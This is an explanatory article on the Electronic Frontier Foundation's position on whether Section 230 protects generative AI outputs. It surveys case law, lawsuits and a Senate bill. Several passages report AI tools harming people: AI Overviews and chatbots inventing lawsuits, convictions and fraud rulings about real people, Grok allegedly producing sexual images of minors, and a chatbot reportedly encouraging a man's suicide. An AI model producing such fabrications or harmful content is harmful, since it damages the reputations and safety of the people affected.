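# The Electronic Frontier Foundation on Section 230 and liability for generative AI outputs

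## What does Section 230 do, and why is generative AI a hard case for it?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US federal law passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for what other people say through them. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally not the forum. Social networks, review sites and comment sections rely on this protection. Generative AI tools, such as chatbots and image generators, fit the law poorly because they produce text and pictures that no other person wrote or drew in exactly that form.

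The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US nonprofit that has campaigned and litigated for privacy and free speech online since 1990, is one of the law's oldest defenders. It defends the law more for the sake of users than of companies. EFF's *On Its 30th Birthday, Section 230 Remains The Lynchpin For Users' Speech* (2026) argues that services that could be sued over their users' posts would remove lawful speech, probably on a large scale, rather than spend money defending it, and that only the biggest services would survive the lawsuits.

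### The text and its exceptions

Section 230 grew out of a 1995 New York case, Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy. Prodigy ran message boards and deleted some messages for bad taste. The court treated it as a publisher for doing so and held it responsible for a libellous message it had left up. CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what it carried, had won a similar case. A service that removed some messages therefore ran a greater risk of liability than one that reviewed nothing, and Prodigy said it could not read all of its more than 60,000 daily postings. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, the leading opinion on the law's limits, Kozinski (2008) concluded that Congress meant to spare services the choice between taking on that liability and not moderating at all.

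Under the main provision, § 230(c)(1), no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (roughly, any service that lets many people reach a server) may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider." Most disputes are over whether the information came from "another" provider. *47 USCS § 230* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online.

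Because of the words "in whole or in part", a piece of content can have more than one information content provider. If a service shares responsibility for a post that a user wrote, the post no longer comes only from "another", and the service loses its protection for that post. Courts decide this item by item, so a news site can be protected for its readers' comments but not for the article above them.

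Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 does not affect. These include federal criminal law and intellectual property law, so a service cannot use Section 230 as a defence to a federal prosecution or to a copyright suit over an AI model's training data or outputs. Courts disagree about whether the intellectual property exception covers a person's state-law right to control the commercial use of their name and face. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, limited the exception to federal intellectual property in Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007), while the Third Circuit let a newsreader's state-law claim proceed in Hepp v. Facebook (2021). The split matters for digital replicas, which are computer-generated likenesses of a real person's face or voice. The other exceptions, which PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §230* summarises, preserve communications-privacy law, certain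 claims and state charges over sex trafficking, and state laws that do not conflict with Section 230.

### Roommates.com and the material contribution test

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people who wanted one, and carried about 150,000 active listings. Before searching or posting, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, along with their preferences for a housemate on the same three points. They chose their answers from drop-down menus written by the company. Someone looking for a room, for instance, had to pick either "I will live with children" or "I will not live with children". The site used the answers to create a profile page and to filter searches and email alerts. Subscribers could also write what they liked in a blank "Additional Comments" box at the end.

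Two fair housing groups sued, arguing that the site did online what the Fair Housing Act forbids a broker to do in person. A trial judge dismissed the federal claims, citing Section 230. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit largely reversed that decision by eight votes to three.

The difficulty was the meaning of "development". A broad reading covers almost anything a website does with a post, including ranking it or making it searchable, and would leave no protection. If the word covers only what originates entirely with the site, the words "in part" have no effect. Kozinski, writing for the majority, took development to mean contributing to whatever makes the content unlawful, so a site loses protection "if it contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct." Later courts have widely used this material contribution test.

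Under the test, some parts of the site were protected and others were not. The company was the information content provider for the questions because it had written them. It was also partly responsible for the profiles, even though subscribers selected the answers, because it required them to choose from a fixed set in order to join. Kozinski compared the subscriber to a projectionist, who may push the last button before a film appears but is not its sole producer. The search and email filters also lost protection because they hid listings by the same criteria. The comments box remained protected, even though some subscribers wrote plainly discriminatory things there, because the company had not told them what to write and published their words unchanged.

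In the opinion, a neutral tool is one that people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes without the service pushing them toward the unlawful ones. An ordinary search engine that answers a query for a "white roommate" qualifies. A site also keeps its protection when it corrects spelling or trims a user's post for length, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message that someone "did not steal the artwork", because that edit creates the libel. The majority said close cases should be decided in favour of protection.

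Judge McKeown argued in dissent that the majority had confused whether the site was immune with whether it had broken housing law, and had left services without a clear rule for when they are immune. The second objection is persuasive again now that the tools in dispute write whole paragraphs.

### Unprotected does not mean liable

The 2008 decision rejected most of Roommates.com's Section 230 defence but did not find that the company had discriminated against anyone. The judges sent the case back, and Roommates.com won in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit held that the Fair Housing Act does not apply to a person's choice of housemate within a shared home.

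Without Section 230's protection, a plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. In a defamation suit, the elements are a false statement of fact about the plaintiff that reached someone else, at least negligence by the defendant, and usually harm. In a negligence suit, they are a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and damage caused by the breach.

The radio host Mark Walters failed to meet these requirements when he sued OpenAI over false statements about him in a ChatGPT output. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 under ordinary defamation law. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the court found that ChatGPT's warnings would have kept any reasonable reader from taking the output as fact, and that OpenAI had not been negligent because it had worked to reduce such errors. A defendant may also have a First Amendment defence.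 In *Section 230*, an overview written for Congress, Brannon and Holmes (2024) thought this defence would probably be less extensive than Section 230.

Section 230 adds a chance to have a claim dismissed before the parties start exchanging documents and testimony. For a small defendant, the cost of that exchange may matter more than the verdict. This protection has narrowed in the Ninth Circuit. EFF's Cope (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a service that fails to win dismissal under Section 230 there can no longer appeal immediately.

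### Who provides the information in an output?

An AI tool's output, the text, image or sound it returns to a prompt, draws on several contributors whose roles support different conclusions under § 230(c)(1). A forum post is simpler because it has one author and the forum's role is easy to describe.

Third parties created most of the training data, including web pages, books and pictures. Training uses this material to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which word is likely to follow which. The model then generates new sentences from those parameters, ordinarily without storing and reproducing the original documents. It can produce a sentence about a real person that appears nowhere in the data.

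The developer, the company or person that builds the model, also helps shape the output. It chooses the training data, decides which kinds of answer to reward in later training, and may attach standing instructions to every conversation. Some tools fetch live web pages and quote or summarise them, which makes them much more like a search engine. The user may ask only a bare question or may dictate the unlawful content almost word for word.

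The examples in Roommates.com help with the clearer cases. If a user pastes in their own libel and asks for a spelling check, the chatbot does no more than a neutral editor. If it summarises a news report and drops the word "not", it has made the kind of edit that would make a website lose its protection. Many outputs fall between these cases, in what EFF's *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026) calls a grey area between aggregating what already exists and fabricating something harmful. To apply the test to them, a court must work out who supplied the part that made the output unlawful, and even the developer of a model with billions of parameters may be unable to tell the court.

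AI companies have some support in the statute's text. The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* counts "access software providers" among interactive computer services, and its definition of them includes providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate it. Summarising a web page is close to digesting it. But this shows only that an AI company can be the kind of service Section 230 covers, not that the words in its output are somebody else's.

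Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal (quoted in Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*). His opinion does not bind judges, but it makes it harder to argue that the drafters wanted the law to protect such content.

### Where the courts stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have held that Section 230 protects the content of a generative AI output. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that no court had ruled on the question. The closest thing to a ruling since then went against protection.

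Bouck v. Meta concerned Facebook and Instagram ads for a stock scam. The ads showed well-known financial figures offering tips and led people into WhatsApp groups, where swindlers persuaded them to buy a Chinese penny stock that became nearly worthless. The victims alleged that the swindlers built the ads with Meta's own tools, including Advantage+ Creative, which uses generative AI to alter an advertiser's images and write variations on its text. Meta argued that the tools were neutral. On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in Northern California refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The same court had ruled the same way in Forrest v. Meta (2024), over fake cryptocurrency ads.

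The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes Seeborg's opinion at length. He relied in part on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad asking whether people were interested in "making 10% weekly returns". The tool produced that and added lines he had not suggested, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised steady income from a proven system. Seeborg granted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." According to Tushnet's *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), he distinguished structuring the information that users provide, which Section 230 allows, from creating information.

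In his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman suggests that Bouck could be read to mean Section 230 covers a model's output only when it repeats a user's words verbatim. Seeborg did not need to go that far, because the new lines in Bouck were themselves part of the alleged fraud. Under Roommates.com, Section 230 could still protect a tool that puts harmless words around a user's lie. Seeborg also had to take the victims' allegations as true at that stage, and he made no finding about what the tool had written for these scammers. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision binds no other court. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion suit, Suddeth v. Meta, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scam ads.

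In June Seeborg dismissed the Bouck plaintiffs' case too. They had earlier got past Section 230 on the theory that Meta helped to write the ads. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped, the suit was about false statements that led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars state-law suits of that type.

Other decisions involve AI but don't address liability for the content it generates. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, reports that in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024) the Northern California court let X keep its protection when it used AI to moderate posts, but taking down a user's post is very different from writing one. Courts are also split over recommendation algorithms. The Third Circuit denied protection to TikTok's personalised feed in Anderson v. TikTok (2024), and a New York appeals court rejected that approach the next year in Patterson v. Meta.

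The chatbot cases have tended to be argued on grounds other than Section 230. A researcher who worked on the suit against Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old user told Fortune that the company had not raised Section 230 as a defence. In 2025 a Florida federal court allowed the suit's claims about the chatbot's design to proceed. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which alleges that its Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge said the early stages of the case depend on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

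In August 2026 Crowell still described the protection of generative AI outputs as "an issue of first impression", meaning that no court has settled it. The suits over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may force an answer. Three teenagers from Tennessee allege that Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse images. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies their case as a possible test of Section 230. In a separate proposed class action by women over sexual deepfakes, a California federal judge has declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. If a user supplied the photograph and the request and Grok made the picture, a court will have to decide whose information the picture is.

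## Which AI outputs does EFF say Section 230 protects?

EFF says that whether Section 230 protects an AI output depends on who supplied the part that makes it unlawful. It took this position in a February 2026 paper, *Generative AI and Section 230*, which is only a few paragraphs long, so applying it to real disputes takes some inference.

### The line in the February 2026 paper

EFF describes a spectrum, from harmful content that the user generated, where Section 230 still protects the company behind the tool, to content that the company "materially contributed to in a harmful way", where it does not. This applies the material contribution test from Roommates.com to a user's prompt and the tool's reply.

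A tool can also draw on sources other than the user. If it "simply aggregates existing information, as a search engine does", EFF thinks Section 230 applies, even when the information is defamatory, because someone else had already published it. If the tool fabricates harmful content, the company loses protection. Between these cases, EFF sees a grey area where outputs blend the user's input with the AI's and it is hard to tell whether the AI contributed to the harm. EFF would leave those cases to the courts.

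EFF passes quickly over the difference between information that was already published and information "provided by" someone else, which is what Section 230 covers. Earlier publication online is good evidence that someone else provided a claim, but it is not quite the same thing. A search engine shows a link and a copied excerpt, so the reader can see whose words they are. A chatbot may restate the same accusation in new words, without a link, based on what the model retained from training. EFF does not distinguish between these two cases.

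EFF also writes that when a tool fabricates something "the AI is the creator", and concludes from this that the company is unprotected. A developer might reply that the chatbot is then "another" information content provider, and that the developer merely hosts it. That argument is difficult to make because the statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", and a program is probably neither. The result would also be odd. The law professor Eugene Volokh, quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, wrote in 2023 that immunity for libellous AI output would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

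### One false claim, produced four ways

Suppose an AI tool produces a sentence stating that the city fined a certain plumbing company for fitting lead pipes. The city never did. The sentence could have come about in several ways:

(a) A former customer typed the accusation and asked the tool to polish the wording.

(b) A local newspaper had wrongly reported the fine, and the tool repeated the report to someone who asked about the company.

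(c) The tool merged two accurate web pages, one reporting that the city had fined a different plumber and the other listing complaints about this company.

(d) No page mentioned a fine, and the tool made it up.

The polished accusation falls at the user's end of EFF's spectrum because the customer supplied the lie, and the company can sue the customer for posting it. The classification changes if the tool alters the substance of the accusation. If the customer wrote only that they suspected lead pipes and the tool returned an unqualified statement about a fine, the tool supplied the defamatory part.

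The repeated newspaper report fits the search-engine comparison, and the company again has someone to sue. But the comparison works only if the tool repeats the report accurately. Volokh's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes suits that Sergii Grybniak brought against Google and X. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. The court found that he had failed to register the sale but made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any. According to Grybniak, both companies' AI tools told users that a federal court had held him responsible for fraud or deception. The tools seem to have added this ruling to the Commission's accusation. Under EFF's position, Section 230 would presumably protect an accurate report of the accusation but not the added ruling, though EFF has not discussed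 the case.

The merged pages are harder to classify. EFF describes its grey area as a blend of AI and user input, but here the user typed little more than the company's name. All the information came from third parties, so Google or OpenAI could call the result aggregation. But nobody had published the accusation before, so EFF's reason for protecting aggregation doesn't apply. The tool linked this company to that fine, and that link makes the sentence defamatory. EFF's paper never mentions such a case, but its reasoning implies that the merged claim is unprotected.

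One precedent supports the opposite conclusion. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google search result displayed the words "indecency with a minor" beside the name of a man who had never faced such a charge. His own lawsuit followed a child indecency case in the same document, and Google's software had cut out the text between them. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 protected Google. A developer could argue that an AI summary does the same thing more fluently. But Google's excerpt kept the source's words and marked the cuts without stating that the two cases were connected, whereas an AI tool that writes "the city fined this company" is stating a connection.

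Under EFF's rule, Section 230 does not protect the company behind the tool from liability for the invented fine. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google is mostly this type of case, but he also alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. His evidence is chatbot output to that effect. According to Claims Journal, the Delaware judge called the theory "sensational" but declined to dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

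It can be hard to tell from outside whether an AI tool has merged existing information or invented a claim. James Keene, a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a later overview placed him in prison in Butner, North Carolina. Those details fit Larry Hall, the convicted kidnapper whom the FBI had sent Keene to befriend in prison, so the tool probably confused two men from the same story. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the suit proceed in September 2026.

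### Wolf River Electric and the Munich ruling

The best-documented American example of a merged claim comes from the suit that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, brought against Google in March 2025. Wolf River's *Summons* (2025), with the complaint attached, reproduces an AI Overview stating that the company "is currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit against Wolf River.

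The overview cited four sources. Two of them, an announcement by the attorney general and a local news story, were about a real lawsuit that the attorney general had filed in 2022 against other solar companies and lenders. Wolf River alleges that neither mentioned the company. The other two were a customer review and a newspaper article about homeowners who faced hidden fees when they went solar. Wolf River denies that these reported any such lawsuit, but does not deny that they mentioned the company. Another overview stated that the attorney general sued Wolf River "along with other solar companies" in 2022. A third listed Wolf River among "solar lending companies", although it makes no loans.

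Wolf River calls the claim fabricated. More specifically, the sources suggest that the tool added a defendant to a real 2022 lawsuit. Google could accurately say that it aggregated most of what the overviews reported about the lawsuit from four public pages, but none of those pages contained the sentence that allegedly drove customers away. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, according to the complaint.

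No court has yet decided whether Section 230 applies to the case. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. Volokh considers the claim considerably stronger than earlier ones like it, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business (*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

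A German court has decided a very similar dispute. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling cannot show how an American court would apply the statute, but the judges faced the same factual question of whose statement an AI Overview is. Two Munich publishing companies complained about overviews that appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for their online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and linked them to companies they had no connection with, and the first source it listed was a law firm's warning about someone else.

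On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information and that users could check the links. The judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings and, above all, because it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They added that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and that people do not need AI summaries to use the internet. The court therefore ruled that Google could not use the EU rules that shield hosting services and search engines.

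The judges' two main grounds affect EFF's line very differently. If new wording and a new structure are enough to make a summary Google's own, almost every AI summary is unprotected, including an accurate summary of a defamatory article, which EFF would protect. The judges gave more weight to the other ground, that the claims appeared in no source. This ground matches EFF's rule on fabrication and extends it to summaries that merge pages. The judges also noticed that the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. The plumbing company is in the same position when a tool merges two accurate pages, but not when the tool repeats a newspaper's error.

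The ruling is preliminary. Google said it would appeal, Richard Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Four days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a trademark dispute. According to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the Berlin judges thought users see AI summaries as drawn from third-party websites and declined to treat them as the search engine's own commercial communication. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh, relying on a press account of the Munich case, expected that US analysis "would likely be in many ways similar", except that a temporary injunction would be harder to get.

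### Who would protect more, and who less

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest argument for covering generative AI in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She compared ChatGPT to the blank comments box that stayed protected in Roommates.com, because it produces nothing until a user prompts it and does not push users towards unlawful requests. She also argued that its answers consist entirely of third-party information rearranged by an algorithm, and that courts had already protected search excerpts, as in O'Kroley, and autocomplete suggestions. Replying to a reader below the article, she conceded that the rearranging argument was not the strongest and put more weight on the user as the source of the content.

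That argument works well for the customer who types in an accusation, but poorly for someone who asks an innocent question about a plumber and is falsely told that the plumber was fined, because that prompt contains nothing unlawful to attribute to the user.

Miers has since changed her mind. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Reason that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems" that reflect their developers' intentions, so the developers at least partly create the outputs and Section 230 does not protect them. She still wants developers to have some protection and expects that a new immunity for content with mixed authorship will eventually be necessary. She finds it hard to justify liability where a company took reasonable precautions and a user deliberately got around them. In its February paper, EFF therefore reads the existing statute more favourably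 to AI companies than Miers now does.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that generally supports Section 230, would protect less than EFF would. Its *Sorry Sydney* argues that language models generate new content and do not republish anyone's. At most, the people who wrote the training data, the developer and the user create an output together, and the statute does not protect a service that develops content even "in part". Public Knowledge also rejects the defence that a claim came from somewhere else. A person who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then repeats their claims in a new video is liable for that video, and the group sees no reason to treat a chatbot differently.

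The joint creation argument is too broad. It would make a chatbot responsible for a whole post in which it only fixed a comma, which the material contribution test rules out. The YouTube comparison is a better objection to EFF. It applies directly to a tool that was trained on a false newspaper report and later restates the claim as fact in new wording. EFF responds that the content was already online, but Public Knowledge rejects that defence. A tool that quotes and links to the article has a much stronger claim to protection under either view.

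The legal disagreement stems from a disagreement about who should be liable for mistakes. Public Knowledge regards lawsuits as one of the few checks on companies that rush models to market. It accepts that small companies find litigation harder to afford, but observes that small restaurants do too, and nobody proposes to reduce their liability for food poisoning.

EFF agrees with Chris Cox, the law's co-author, about fabricated content. His remark that Section 230 "will not be a defense," which seems to support Public Knowledge, was about content that ChatGPT creates. Cox and EFF may differ on how much a tool can contribute to content before the company loses protection. Reason reports that Cox told the Washington Post that to be protected, a company "must not have contributed to the creation or development" of the disputed content. Taken literally, that would exclude a tool that contributed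 anything at all, while EFF asks whether the tool contributed to the harm. EFF's test is closer to what the courts have held since 2008.

Some practising lawyers draw the line where Cox seems to. Baughman (2026), whose firm represents Starbuck against Google, argues in *Defamation by chatbot* that generative AI is meant to create new content and that Section 230 never granted immunity for that. She says her argument is most persuasive when the plaintiff can prove that the false statement existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it, and EFF would reach the same result on those facts.

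### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the First Amendment

EFF has also defended AI outputs on constitutional grounds, where it puts much more emphasis on what developers contribute. It did so in Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of the service's chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. The federal judge in Orlando let the suit go ahead in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, as quoted by the free-speech group FIRE.

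In June 2025, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital-rights group, filed a joint amicus brief asking a federal trial judge to certify an important legal question for immediate review. Without that certification, a party normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) does not discuss Section 230.

The two groups describe the human choices behind a chatbot's words. Developers choose the training data and pay people to label it. They write rules for what the model should and should not say, and have reviewers grade its draft answers against the company's standard. A company could tell reviewers to reward answers critical of abortion. As an example of a more direct instruction, the brief cites reports that programmers at X had told its chatbot to emphasise allegations of a "white genocide" in South Africa. These count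 as expressive choices even if the developer does not control or foresee each sentence. The groups compare these choices to a cable company's choice of channels, which the Supreme Court has treated as speech.

Users also express themselves through chatbots. When someone requests a poem about trees or a polite email asking a neighbour to turn the music down, CDT and EFF regard the output as "primarily the expression of the user" and the chatbot as a tool. Users also have a right to receive information, whether or not its source has any rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post without deciding whether foreign governments had a right to send it.

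The groups took no position on whether Garcia should win, and they wrote that recognising outputs as speech would not rule out liability. They worried that without such recognition a legislature could dictate what chatbots tell people, for example by requiring them to present evolution as controversial. The judge declined to send the question to an appeals court, as EFF notes in its post about the brief. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia, so the case produced no appellate ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech.

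### Can an output be the developer's speech and someone else's information?

The Garcia brief and the February paper are in tension. The more an output expresses the developer's choices, the more the developer looks responsible "in part" for creating it, and Section 230 protects only information from another provider. Neither document addresses this tension, so the analysis here is inference, not EFF's stated view.

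A plaintiff suing an AI company could quote the account of training and grading in CDT and EFF's Garcia brief to show that the company helped to write the output. The brief relies on Moody v. NetChoice, in which the Supreme Court recognised in 2024 that a platform engages in its own expression when it curates a feed. Weeks later, in Anderson, the Third Circuit used Moody against TikTok, reasoning that its recommendations were its own expression rather than somebody else's information, so Section 230 did not cover them. Miers's later view of chatbots likewise treats developers' expression as a reason to hold them responsible.

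The First Amendment and Section 230 arguments are compatible for outputs that the brief classes as mainly the user's expression. If a user dictates a defamatory email and the chatbot improves its grammar, the accusation is the user's speech under the First Amendment and the user's information under Section 230. The developer's influence on the tone does not matter, because the tone is not what makes the email unlawful. A developer can therefore express something through an output without contributing to the illegal part of it.

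This answer fails if "the user's expression" is read too broadly, and the brief reads it very broadly. CDT and EFF discuss a journalist who was astonished when his prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to output a confession of secret desires. They treat the confession as reflecting his expression because he had in effect asked the program to play a part, even though he did not realise it. That reading does little harm in a First Amendment argument, where the aim is to show that a human's speech is at stake. Under Section 230, it would make users the source of claims they never thought of, and developers would regain protection for the fabrications that the February paper leaves unprotected. To keep the two positions consistent, EFF would have to count an output as the user's information only when the user supplied the unlawful part.

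The right to receive information avoids the conflict because it does not depend on whose speech the output is. A court could hold that the public has a right to read what a chatbot produces, and that a legislature may not freely censor it, while still treating a fabricated accusation as the developer's responsibility. The developer would lose Section 230 immunity but could still rely on the constitutional limits on defamation law, such as the rule that a public figure must prove the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

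## Why does EFF oppose bills that would remove the protection?

EFF accepts that Section 230 does not protect content an AI fabricates, so it does not object to every lawsuit over an AI output. It opposes several bills in Congress because they would also expose services to suits over what users write, or push services to delete lawful speech. It would prefer that courts apply the existing law first.

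### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993) in June 2023. The bill, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Senate, 2023), would remove a service's protection from any federal or state claim or charge if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. It defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

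The sponsors gave deepfakes as their main example. Hawley said Congress should not repeat the mistake it had made with social media companies, and Blumenthal wanted AI companies to take responsibility for their business decisions while they were still developing products (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, 2023). On the Senate floor in December 2023, Hawley described a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. He said the bill imposed no new standards on anyone and would let parents go to court on the "same terms as anybody else" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, 2023).

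Two days before that speech, EFF and about a dozen other organisations, from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity, wrote to the Senate's leaders against the bill. The R Street Institute's *S. 1993 Coalition Letter* (2023) mainly objected that the bill did not require the AI to have contributed to what made the content unlawful. It gave the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has a platform's AI tool sing them. The musician alone made up the lies, but the tool's provider would lose its protection because the conduct involved generative AI.

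The signatories also thought the definition covered predictive text. Suppose a user of a forum with that feature is writing a false accusation that the city fined a plumber for fitting lead pipes. The user types "lead" and accepts the suggestion "pipes". Section 230 currently protects the forum, whose tool did no more than a neutral editor would. Under S. 1993, the plumber would argue that predictive text generates new text from what a person types, that the forum provided the tool, and that publishing the accusation involved the tool because one word came from it. If the judge agreed, the forum would have to defend the case without Section 230, even though it had contributed nothing false.

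If the user ignored the suggestions, the plumber's argument would be much weaker. The signatories warned that a platform could face liability for all its users' posts just because it offered predictive text. This stretches the wording, since a tool that nobody used for a post is hard to describe as part of the conduct behind a suit over that post. They make a better practical point, which is that a platform often cannot tell which posts its tools helped to write, because users save and paste text. A plaintiff who plausibly alleged that AI was involved could therefore force the platform into expensive litigation.

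The bill would cover far more posts if services used AI for moderation. If the forum used a language model to review the accusation and left it up, the plumber would be suing over a decision made with generative AI. The bill preserved subsection (c)(2)(A), which separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but that provision does not cover decisions to leave material up. The signatories also noted that judges can rarely settle disputes over good faith at the start of a case, because those disputes depend on facts.

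The forum might have argued that a tool limited to words falls outside the definition, which joins text, video, images and audio with "and". The letter shortened this list to "[content]" and did not mention the argument. A judge would probably have rejected it, because it would also exempt a text-only chatbot.

The letter's signatories also warned that the bill would expose services to hostile state laws that Section 230 now blocks. They cited a 2023 Texas proposal to create civil liability for services that let residents read about obtaining abortion pills. The First Amendment might still have defeated such a law, but services would have lost Section 230, the cheaper defence. The signatories also predicted that a user who manipulated ChatGPT into writing a libel could repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit, because the bill removed protection only from providers. This second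 outcome seems less likely, since a user who deliberately extracts a lie is at least partly responsible for developing it.

Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom and the contact for the letter, went further than the letter did. In a statement that TechFreedom published as his view rather than the coalition's, he said that a platform wishing to avoid liability for everything it carried would have to "revert entirely to pre-AI technology".

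Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The transcript in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* shows that his reasons only partly matched the coalition's. He complained that the Commerce Committee had neither debated the bill nor heard testimony on it, and he did not want trial lawyers suing every AI company while the United States was competing with China. But he also called Section 230 "too broad" and proposed withdrawing it from large companies that engage in censorship, which would penalise the moderation that the law was meant to make possible. S. 1993 went no further, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct.

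### Letting the courts go first

In its February 2026 paper, EFF argues more broadly against legislating now because it thinks it would be "exceedingly hard" to write a law that protects users' rights before courts have clarified how Section 230 applies to generative AI. It expects rulings on particular facts to give clearer guidance. S. 1993 is an example of the problem. Its sponsors had almost no cases to work from, and their wording treated an invented accusation the same as a suggested word.

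In July 2023, a month after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, EFF published a list of questions for anyone proposing rules on generative AI. The first was whether a new law was necessary. EFF suggested that lawmakers worried about misinformation could start by reviewing and, where necessary, strengthening the resources for enforcing existing laws on fraud and defamation. Courts had spent decades balancing those laws against free expression, and EFF saw little sense in reopening the same questions for one technology. It also asked whether a proposed rule would stop the people causing the harm. For example, a visible watermark on AI images may prevent honest mistakes, but a fraudster can crop it out.

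The 2023 post does not discuss Section 230, but its advice depends on how courts read that law, because existing defamation law is useful against an AI company only if Section 230 does not block the suit. EFF's view is that Section 230 does not block suits over fabricated accusations, but no court has confirmed this, so a person with such a claim has to start an expensive lawsuit without knowing whether a judge will agree.

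An obvious objection to EFF's position is that the courts are taking too long. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later the courts still haven't settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI outputs. Cases often end before a judge reaches Section 230 or are decided on other grounds, as happened in Garcia and Walters. Wolf River and Google spent ten months disputing which court should hear their case. The next person with a claim still has no precedent on immunity.

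The delay has probably done less damage than this reply suggests, because the best-known chatbot suits have gone ahead despite the uncertainty. But nobody can count the people who never sued, and lawyers who are paid only if they win have reason to avoid untested claims. A new statute would not have ended the uncertainty at once either, because judges would have had to decide what "involves" meant, perhaps over several years.

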